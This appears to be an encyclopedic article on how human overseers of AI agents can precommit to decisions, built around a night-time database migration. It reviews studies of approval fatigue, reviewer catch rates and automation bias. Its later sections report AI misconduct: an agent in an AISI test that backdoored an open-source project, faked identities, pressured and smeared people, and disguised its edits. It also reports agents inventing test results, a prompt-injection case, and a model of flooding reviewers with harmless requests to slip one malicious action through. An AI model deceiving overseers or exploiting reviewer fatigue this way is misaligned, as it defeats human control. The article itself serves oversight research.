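# Precommitment by human overseers of AI agents

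## Overseeing an agent and deciding in advance

An overseer of an AI agent precommits by deciding, before the agent starts work, how to answer some of its requests, and by making those answers hard to change while the agent runs. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It might run commands, edit files, query databases or send payments. Unlike a chatbot that drafts a command for a person to run, an agent runs the command itself. The overseer is the person who may approve, refuse or stop what the agent does. An overseer who also runs the system is usually called an operator.

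Some steps do irreversible damage, so the people who set up an agent commonly make it stop before such a step and send the overseer an approval prompt, a request to allow that one action. The prompt is usually short, with the command or a summary of it, a sentence or two on the purpose, and two buttons. It may appear as a box on a screen or a notification on a phone.

The overseer can do more than approve or refuse a request. Approval may cover the single action or, in some systems, every action of the same kind for the rest of the session. Refusing leaves the agent running and free to look for another way to reach the same goal, while stopping the agent ends the run and leaves the work in whatever state it had reached. The overseer can also ask a question first, which takes time, or do nothing and let the request expire. Depending on how the system is configured, an expired request may count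 as a refusal, leave the agent suspended, or, if the configuration is careless, even count as consent. A decision the overseer makes at the moment of the request is live judgment, as opposed to one made beforehand.

### A request at 02:10

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new layout. The overseer gives the job to an agent in the evening, because few customers use the service at night, and goes to bed. The agent creates new tables and copies the records into them in batches. The old tables stay in place during the copying, so the disk must hold nearly everything twice for some hours. At 02:10 an approval prompt wakes the overseer. The disk is filling faster than expected, and the agent requests permission to delete the old tables. The disk will be full in ten minutes. The database will then accept no new records, and the company's service will begin to fail.

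Deletion would free the space at once. If the copying has gone wrong and the latest backup is unusable, it would also destroy the only complete set of customer records, and the overseer can hardly check either point from a phone in ten minutes. Refusing protects the records but frees no space unless the agent finds something harmless to remove instead. Stopping the run keeps the disk from filling further, but leaves a half-finished migration for somebody to sort out. The overseer could sensibly ask whether the agent has compared the new tables with the old ones, but the answer might take three of the ten minutes, and the overseer would still have to decide whether to believe it.

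Almost all of this was foreseeable. At six in the evening the overseer could have looked up the free space, tested the backup and decided what should happen to the old tables if the disk ran short. The question is whether to make that decision in the evening and, if so, whether to leave it open to revision at 02:10.

### What precommitment is

Two economists working on unrelated problems gave the idea its modern form in the mid-1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that a person who draws up the best possible plan of spending for the years ahead will generally not follow it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In Strotz's model, the person weighs each future satisfaction by a discount function λ(t − τ), which depends on the time between the date of the judgment, τ, and the date of the satisfaction, t. As τ moves forward, the weights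 shift, and the original plan may no longer be the best one. Only discounting at a constant rate, λ(t) = kᵗ, rules this out, because the relative importance of any two future dates then stays the same as they approach.

Invented numbers can illustrate the reversal on the night of the migration. Suppose checking the backup at 02:10 causes the overseer 7 units of discomfort and saves 10 units of trouble six hours later. At noon the day before, the overseer gives a weight of 0.55 to anything 14 hours away and 0.52 to anything 20 hours away. The discomfort then counts as 3.85 and the benefit as 5.2, so the overseer fully intends to check. At 02:10 the discomfort is immediate and has a weight of 1, while the benefit, now six hours away, has a weight of 0.6. The discomfort now counts as 7 and the benefit as 6, so the overseer taps "approve" without checking and goes back to sleep, despite having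 learned nothing new about the database since noon.

According to Strotz, a person who foresees such a reversal can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, in which the person binds their future conduct, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaviour. Strotz gave a small example of his own: he had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. The other is consistent planning, in which the person accepts that their later self will disobey and chooses the best plan that the later self will actually carry out. An overseer who starts the migration at nine in the morning, having learned that their night-time approvals are unreliable, is planning consistently but has not precommitted. Strotz thought precommitment was not more common because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something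 up to keep their options open.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described self-binding by a negotiator, who gains power over an adversary by giving up freedom of choice. Both economists describe a person who is better off with fewer options, but Schelling's negotiator benefits entirely from the effect on the adversary.

The social theorist Jon Elster brought much of this together under the figure of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a book of 2000, Elster describes the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) as an attempt to characterise precommitment, and the later book as a more systematic analysis. As Verbeek (2007) reports in *Rational Self-Commitment*, Elster defines precommitment as acting now to leave oneself fewer options later, when doing so is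 easier than doing the right thing later without being bound. For an overseer, testing a backup and locking the old tables at six in the evening may be easier than resisting a plausible request at 02:10.

That definition would exclude penalties, since they leave every option in place, but Strotz plainly included them. The broader usage is more practical for overseers, under which a precommitment is a step a person takes now that removes, delays or adds a burden to a choice that would otherwise be open later. This usage doesn't settle whether the earlier self has any authority over the later one. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, frames this as the question of which Ulysses the shipmates should trust.

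Under the definition in *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), the people who adopt a commitment device must themselves be the source of the risk that their plan will fail. Many safety settings for agents do not meet this condition. If an agent needs permission to delete tables, and the overseer can grant it with one tap, the setting restrains the agent but not the overseer. It becomes a precommitment only if it also restricts the overseer's ability to grant permission.

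### Elster's techniques at 02:10

Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, names four precommitment techniques: people remove an option, make it more burdensome, make it available only after a delay, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. Schelling (1980) gives several everyday examples in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, an essay on people who struggle with themselves as if with another person.

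To remove the option, the overseer could revoke permission to delete tables from both the agent's account and their own night-time account, leaving it only with the daytime database team. An approval at 02:10 would then have no effect. Schelling's essay describes a corporate dining room that works the same way. Employees phone in their lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, when their resolve is high, and the kitchen serves them nothing else. An overseer who removes an option needs to be fairly sure that nothing that happens during the night will require it.

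An overseer can precommit by making an option harder or more embarrassing to choose without removing it. Schelling's sleepers do this by putting the alarm clock across the room. An overseer could require every approval of a deletion to include the typed names of the tables and the result of a test restore from the backup, with a copy sent to the whole team. At 02:10, meeting these requirements would take most of the ten minutes. They also make the overseer check whether the backup can be restored, which should decide the matter, so they help even when the overseer goes on to approve the deletion.

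With a delay, the overseer can approve the deletion at 02:10, but it happens only at 10:00, and until then anyone on the team can withdraw the approval. In this case, the disk would fill in ten minutes, and the delay lasts nearly eight hours. A delay on deletion therefore works only if something keeps the disk from filling in the meantime, such as pausing the copying as soon as a deletion request is pending.

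Ignorance is the strangest of the four to apply to oversight, because an overseer's job is to know what the agent is doing. The overseer could have deletion requests refused automatically at night and read about them at breakfast, much as people put cigarettes or sweets out of sight. But a request to delete customer records on a filling disk is a sign that the migration has gone off course, and the overseer wouldn't see it until morning. It is safer to hide only the option to delete. The phone can show that the run has paused for lack of space without offering a button for deleting anything.

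### What an overseer can fix beforehand

The techniques concern how a person binds a later choice, which is separate from what the person commits to. An overseer can commit to four kinds of answer: a refusal, an approval, a stop or a wait. Each normally has a trigger, the stated condition under which it takes effect.

The simplest precommitment is a refusal decided in advance. For example, the overseer of a database migration might decide that the agent may not delete any table that existed before the migration began, whatever reason it gives. The overseer also has to consider what the agent will do instead. If the disk is filling up, the agent may try to delete log files or old backups, which a refusal that covers only tables will not prevent.

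Approving an action in advance can help because the overseer may be unreachable when the agent asks at 02:10, or may refuse something harmless out of alarm. So in the evening the overseer allows the agent to delete, without asking, any temporary files it created during the run. The overseer gives up the chance to refuse later, since the files will be gone before anyone could object, but is not woken by several requests that did not need attention. An approval can also depend on strict conditions. For example, the overseer might allow the agent to delete an old table once its row count matches that of the new table and a restore from the backup has succeeded, although a matching row count does not prove that the contents match.

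Setting a stop means deciding in advance when the whole run ends, rather than ruling on a single action within it. The overseer may decide that copying ends if the disk is 85 percent full, and that the old tables stay in service. Had this rule been in force, the request at 02:10 might never have arisen. Telling the agent to stop is enough for a task such as reading web pages, but a migration also needs an instruction about the state in which to leave things, because breaking off in the middle of a batch can leave customers with part of their history in each set of tables.

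An overseer can commit in advance to a waiting period without committing to an answer. In this case, the overseer commits to making no decision about the old tables before nine in the morning, when colleagues will be at work and the backup can be tested properly. This is useful when the overseer is more worried about deciding at that hour than about the proposal itself, since deleting the tables may be reasonable once somebody has checked the copy. If the agent can pause safely, the seven-hour wait only delays the migration. If it can't, waiting amounts to letting the disk fill up.

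A default for expired requests is a weaker arrangement than any of these. If the overseer sets silence to count as refusal, a request is refused when nobody responds, but an overseer who does respond can still approve it out of bad judgment.

### Hard and soft binding

Hard binding makes the later choice impossible, as when no account available at night has the right to delete tables. Soft binding only makes the choice slower, harder or more visible, for example by requiring the overseer to fill in a form that the whole team will see to restore that right.

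Economists often define hard and soft commitments differently. Bryan and colleagues call a commitment hard if it carries substantial economic penalties or rewards, and soft if its consequences are mainly psychological. By their definition, a savings account on which the owner forfeits interest after a missed instalment is hard, but it is soft in the sense used here because the owner can still miss the instalment. Bryan and colleagues do treat commitment as a spectrum, with the complete removal of a choice at the far end, and that idea applies readily to overseers.

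How hard an arrangement is to get around depends on how much time the overseer has. A procedure that takes thirty minutes is a soft obstacle on an ordinary afternoon, but an overseer with only ten minutes to answer the request at 02:10 can't complete it, so it is as hard an obstacle as a missing key. This can be an advantage, since a modest obstacle may be enough to protect the overseer during a short period of poor judgment. Schelling's 1980 essay describes a smoker who grinds the last cigarettes down the waste disposal and is out three hours later looking for an open shop. The tactic fails as a way to quit smoking, but a three-hour delay would have carried the overseer past 02:20. The same delay makes a soft rule dangerous when the fixed answer is wrong, because an overseer who sees the mistake may have no time to correct it.

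A precommitment that depends on another person is usually weaker than it looks. Schelling's bargaining essay points out that either party to a contract can agree to release the other. If a colleague must confirm every deletion and answers the phone at 02:11, the rule is only as strong as the colleague's willingness to say no to a worried friend. The rule would be stronger if the colleague were hard to reach, but the colleague may be needed in an emergency.

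### Plans, resolutions, delegation and threats

People settle things in advance in several ways that fall short of precommitment, and the closest to it is a plan. Verbeek, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, describes plans as partial and resistant to reconsideration. Someone who has decided to attend a conference stops weighing whether to go, and reconsiders only on learning something new. An overseer who writes "keep the old tables until Friday" in the project notes has a plan. It guides the decision at 02:10 but does not obstruct a different one, and the agent's message about the disk is the kind of new information that leads people to reconsider a plan.

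Philosophers disagree about whether a decision alone can bind. Elster holds that it cannot, and that a person who expects their preferences to change has to alter the situation itself. Scott Shapiro argues that a genuine decision removes the alternative because it closes the matter. Verbeek replies that people could then cure weakness of will simply by deciding, and nobody could genuinely decide one thing and then do another. This reply seems right, and overseers have a practical reason to accept it, since a decision they make at six in the evening and keep in their heads doesn't change what the approve button does at 02:10. Verbeek thinks a decision can give a person a good reason to hold firm. That is valuable, but an overseer who has just woken up still has to judge whether to act on that reason.

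A private resolution, such as a silent promise never to approve a deletion from bed, is even weaker than a written plan because nobody else will notice when it lapses. Resolve still has some value. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, holds that some benefits of self-control may be out of reach without restraint. But unaided resolve often fails. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, in which 52 percent were confident of success and 12 percent achieved it. If the overseer announces the resolution to the team, it becomes a soft precommitment, because breaking it now has consequences.

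Delegation moves the decision to another person. If a colleague on the night shift takes the request at 02:10, the company probably gets a more alert judge, but the colleague still decides only when the request arrives. Delegation becomes precommitment when the overseer also gives up the power to reclaim the decision, as Schelling's dieters do when they give a trustworthy friend the authority to police their calories.

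A threat looks like precommitment but has a different purpose. In Schelling's bargaining essay, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price plus the forfeit would exceed what the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it. Otherwise, Schelling says, the buyer has needlessly surrendered flexibility. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) accordingly separates strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. The overseer's precommitment is nonstrategic because it works by changing the overseer's own conduct, so the lock on the old tables protects the records even if the agent doesn't know about it.

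Some research on interfaces uses "pre-commitment" differently, to mean that people write down their own view of a case before they see the machine's advice, so that the advice does not influence their first impression. An overseer could do this at 02:10 by noting what should happen to the old tables before opening the agent's explanation. This changes the order in which the overseer thinks but removes no options, since the overseer can still approve the deletion after reading the explanation.

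## How well people judge an agent's requests as they arrive

Whether the overseer should decide about the old tables at six in the evening depends partly on how well they would judge the agent's request at 02:10. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses. Estimates from 2026 range from about one in seven to about three in four. The studies used different prompts and reviewers, and dangerous requests were rare in one study and common in the others, which probably accounts for much of the spread.

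### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The lowest estimate, which has by far the largest sample, comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and by default it had asked the user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company announced that a classifier, a model that sorts each proposed action into allowed or blocked, would take over most of this reviewing on several of its plans. The experiment compared the classifier with people.

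Anthropic hired the 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Using these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

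The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The early rate matters more for the overseer of the migration, who may have seen only a handful of prompts by 02:10. Even early on, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so tiredness from earlier prompts cannot be the main reason they missed them.

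The 13.6 percent may not apply to an overseer at work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and someone who assumes that nothing in a test environment can really break has little reason to refuse anything. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The dangerous commands were also planted, whereas an agent's real mistakes tend to arise from the task and come with a reason, which could make them harder to spot than a command with no context. Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it reported the result in the same announcement that made the product the default.

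In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation wear people down, but notes that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands. Willison also wants more independent evidence to confirm Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

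Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Of those under the classifier, 2.4 percent did. Nobody assigned these users to a mode, so the two groups may have given the agent different kinds of work. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, and these users were working on their own projects.

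The classifier is worse at catching real cases of an agent overstepping than at catching planted commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that the classifier let through 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from the company's own sessions. Some of those actions were collected only because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in their own work. The earlier account calls the classifier "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Deleting a company's customer tables is such a change, and the advice is sound only if users review these changes carefully.

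### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in the earlier account. The company takes this to suggest that many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. That concession weakens the argument a good deal, because a careful reviewer would approve safe requests too.

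Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the catch rate, and f the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses anyway. The approval rate is then

A = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c).

When dangerous requests are rare, a reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how many of them the reviewer catches. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous and the reviewer refuses 3 percent of the safe ones, perhaps because they are clumsy or irrelevant. A reviewer who catches every dangerous request would approve about 96 percent of all requests, and one who catches none would approve about 97 percent. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, the difference shrinks from one point to a tenth of a point. The rise from 93 to 97 percent also doesn't prove that users have become less careful, since the agent's requests may have become more sensible.

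The same users reject a much larger share of the whole plans that Claude Code proposes, so they can evidently push back on some things. Testing whether they would reject a dangerous command requires knowing which commands are dangerous and observing how users respond to them, as Anthropic did in the experiment.

### Why reviewers let dangerous requests through

Repetition is the best-documented cause. When people answer so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them, it is usually called approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, the same share said they skim requests, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions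 at first but, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". Each harmless approval is some evidence that the next request will be harmless too, and that inference is nearly always right, so the loss of care is not simply laziness.

Of the respondents, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully. They were volunteers describing themselves, and Anthropic's testers might have said much the same. More encouragingly, 76.6 percent said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so most people should at least look twice at a request to delete tables.

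Some people respond to the volume of prompts by giving up on review. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. User review was a contributing factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically. Those 80 cases are failures of oversight, but they don't show how well people judge prompts, because the users weren't reading any. Public reports also rarely describe the problems that reviewers prevented, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch harmful requests.

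Even an attentive reviewer can be unable to judge a request, because prompts typically show a command but not its effect. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, approving a short command such as "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in that script. The request at 02:10 has the same defect, because the command is clear but the prompt does not show whether the copy and the backup are sound.

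*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing information matters. In its leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

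The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each person 12 requests, half of them malicious. The first group saw a conventional prompt and approved 55 percent of the malicious requests. The second also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3 percent. The third also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5 percent. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but in an interface that combined them into one statement of the consequence, and approved 24.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts rather than from how they were presented. The fourth interface's advantage over the plain log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more.

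Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the statement of consequences, so 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the first and 55 minutes with the second. An overseer can spare the extra time for one deletion, but a team that uses the fuller prompt for every routine step will tire its overseers and make them less attentive.

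The overseer also wants the job finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how the person who uses an agent to get something done is also the person who is supposed to restrain it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster, and another, with three hours left before a delivery, stopped reading. In the migration, an overseer who approves the deletion can go straight back to bed and have the job finished by morning. Practitioners' accounts of their own motives are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the motive would be, but the conflict follows from giving one person both roles.

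Finally, the overseer often depends on the agent for the facts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6 percent of respondents doubted that agents always do what they say they are doing, and the bug reports give some reason for that doubt. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 percent of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21 percent, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11 percent. The cases where the agent carried on are harder for an overseer to deal with than the false accounts, because asking whether the copying went well doesn't help much if the agent doesn't know it failed.

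Anthropic designed the classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because it worried that an agent could argue the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the set of real excesses. By contrast, the overseer at 02:10 has very little to go on except the agent's persuasive explanation on their phone.

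### A reviewer with limited capacity

If reviewers get worse with every request, then each harmless request an agent sends has a cost, because it makes the reviewer a little less likely to catch a dangerous one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a model. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer whose reliability after ℓ requests is

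r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action when there are no more than C requests, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent.

Suppose the overseer of the migration has a capacity of 25, and the agent has asked for permission before every batch it copies. Under the model, if the request to delete the old tables comes after 50 others, the overseer has a 50 percent chance of catching a mistake. After 65 others, the chance is 20 percent. If the overseer had let the agent copy the routine batches without asking, the deletion might have been the fifth request, and the chance would have been 100 percent.

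Turan ran the model on 125 actions of the kind coding agents propose, deliberately choosing many hard cases. When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When that reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, 42 percent of the dangerous ones got through. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 did best when sent the riskiest 72 percent, with 22 percent of the dangerous actions getting through, compared with 39 percent when the reviewer saw everything. If few actions are sent for review, the guard lets dangerous ones pass, and if many are sent, the reviewer tires and does the same, so the safest share is somewhere in between.

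An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the guard forwarded 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. When it forwarded 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

This result comes from a model in which Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and the conclusion that more review can reduce safety follows from that assumption. The fall that Anthropic measured, from about 17 to about 5 percent, supports the idea that reviewers' performance declines, but not this particular curve. The model also greatly overstates how well fresh reviewers perform, since it assumes they miss nothing, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.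 How far an overseer should cut the number of requests also depends on the guard. If the guard cannot tell a dangerous deletion from a routine one, the overseer will be better rested but may not see the dangerous request.

### Where people did better

People who work outside the software industry have done much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. One group of 34 approved or refused each of the agent's 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The group blocked 59.6 percent of these and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the day's tasks required, averaging about eight seconds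 per decision.

Some of the remaining failures hardly look like failures. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. If that action is excluded, the group blocked about two thirds of the overreach. A catch rate depends on what someone has decided to count as dangerous, and an unrequested phone call does far less harm than deleting a customer database.

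| Study | Reviewers | Dangerous or excessive requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

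The studies with higher catch rates were also short, and problems came up every two or three requests. People who have just refused a suspicious action watch for the next one. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, as they normally are at work. The higher rates therefore probably reflect how well people judge requests when they are alert and know what an action will do. Anthropic's figure is probably the closer guide to how they judge the fortieth request in an uneventful session, even allowing for the artificial setting.

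People have also caught an agent misbehaving outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

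SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the code. It says the agent then tried to discredit the student from a second account. AISI adds that a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm.

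This was a success for human judgment against an agent that was actively trying to deceive, but it happened under conditions that the overseer of the migration lacks. The agent kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), so people had time to become suspicious and investigate. Neither the student nor the maintainer needed the agent's task to succeed. AISI's own staff were in the overseer's position, and they learned of the activity only on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

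### The case for helping the overseer judge

Mitchell and colleagues argue for improving the conditions in which overseers decide, rather than taking the decision away from them. An agent meets situations that no one tested or listed in advance, so somebody has to be able to judge its actions while it runs. They agree that oversight is failing, and go further than most in arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly watch an automated system gradually lose the skill and attention they would need to step in. But they blame this on how developers and employers have arranged the work.

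Their proposals target particular causes of failure. To discourage reflexive approval, an interface can stop the person at important moments and ask what assumption the approval rests on. At 02:10, that question would bring out the assumption that the backup works. To reduce the number of prompts, the agent can finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as one batch. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and ensure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from its going ahead.

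Employers can also plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the overseer notices. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave 1,053 people one such test each, and 910 failed. A company that ran the test on its own staff would learn how often they catch errors on their own systems, which is more useful than a figure from paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results against the people they were meant to help.

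Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They think these are necessary but not enough, since a tired person may not read them, and an explanation can be wrong or make people too trusting. A third is that well-aligned agents will soon make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human approval could even make matters worse, because if overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, agents trained on those approvals will learn to make requests that are easy to skim.

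The argument is strongest as a reason to doubt that the 13.6 percent figure is fixed in human beings. Hossain and colleagues cut the rate of unsafe approvals from 55 to 24.2 percent by changing what was on the screen. The argument is weaker as a plan for the night of the migration, because Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into many kinds of automation and have not tested the whole package on people overseeing agents. Several of their measures also have to be in place before the agent starts. They note that breaks, rotations and separate roles do not rely on the overseer's judgment, so these measures keep working when that judgment is failing. But an overseer who wakes to a request with a ten-minute limit cannot arrange any of them in time, and can pass the request to a rested colleague only if the company has already put one on duty.

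## Time pressure and automated advice

Under a deadline, people who work with an automated system look at less of the evidence. They often rely more on the system's advice, which helps when the advice is good, but sometimes they set it aside because weighing it also takes time. These effects partly offset one another. Practitioners who use agents mostly describe relying on them more. One told Salerno and colleagues that, when hurrying to finish or deliver work, they often approve the agent's requests with little thought. Experiments that vary the deadline give a better idea of when such haste does harm.

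### Ten minutes with a chatbot

The overseer has ten minutes before the disk fills, the same limit used in a recent experiment with a language model. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. A company that had polluted the local water was offering to address the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept the offer. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's reliability. It lost points for fabrications, writing errors and repetition.

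About half the participants had ten minutes and the rest had thirty. People in a pilot with no time limit had taken twenty minutes on average. Within each group, some participants could consult a chatbot loaded with the documents the whole time, some only in the first third, some only in the last third, and some never.

People given ten minutes averaged 3.80 points if they had the chatbot at the start, 3.49 if they had it throughout, 2.75 if they never had it, and 1.86 if they had it only at the end. With thirty minutes, the order reversed. People with late access or no access averaged about 5.8 points, compared with 4.71 for continuous access and 4.51 for early access. Several of the individual gaps could be due to chance, including the lead of early access over no access at ten minutes, but the overall reversal is statistically strong.

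The essays suggest that this is because people who had started with the chatbot did little new thinking in the extra time. Given twenty more minutes, people who had started alone made about two more arguments that the chatbot had not supplied, while those who had started with the chatbot added almost none.

A person in a hurry can therefore do better by starting with the AI's account. But Zhi and colleagues found no case in their tests of the chatbot misreporting a document, so the experiment shows the effect of time pressure when the advice is accurate. Their participants could also open the documents to check. At 02:10, the agent's summary may be wrong, and the overseer can't inspect the copied tables from a phone.

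### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, or to miss what it fails to flag. In a classic test, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges and responded to events in a simulated flight. Only some had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, but the computer made rare mistakes.

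Students who had the computer responded to 59 percent of the events it did not report, while students working from the gauges alone responded to 97 percent of the same events. Missing an event because the system gave no prompt is an omission error. Students also followed the computer's recommendations about two thirds of the time when the gauges contradicted them, which is a commission error. They had the correct information in front of them in both situations.

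An overseer can make both errors on the same night. It would be a commission error to approve the deletion on the agent's recommendation when the backup is broken. If the overseer sleeps through a faulty copy because the agent sent no warning, that would be an omission error. A better approval prompt can't prevent the omission error, because no prompt appears.

The tendency persisted as the systems improved. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses. The 1999 experiment compared people with and without an aid and did not vary the time they had, so the bias can occur without a deadline. Researchers have since studied whether a deadline makes it worse.

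### What people leave unchecked

Luggage screening provides the most direct evidence of what people stop doing when they are hurried. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images. A grey cover hid each image, and participants moved a small window across it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each image they inspected. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. For half the bags, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time indicated whether there was a threat.

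Accuracy was 90.4 percent with ten seconds and 83.7 percent with five. The five-second group moved the window faster but uncovered less of the image before declaring a bag safe. When a bag contained a weapon, both groups searched about the same area. This makes sense because one knife is enough to reject a bag, while clearing it properly means looking everywhere. Similarly, although one bad sign is enough for an overseer to refuse an agent's request, approving it with good reason requires ruling out every serious problem, and a short deadline reduces that search.

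The hurried group also relied more on habit. Most weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. With ten seconds, people found weapons equally well anywhere in the image, but with five seconds they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in the usual quarter. Similarly, a hurried overseer who has seen migrations fail because of bad row counts might check the row counts and never get to the backup.

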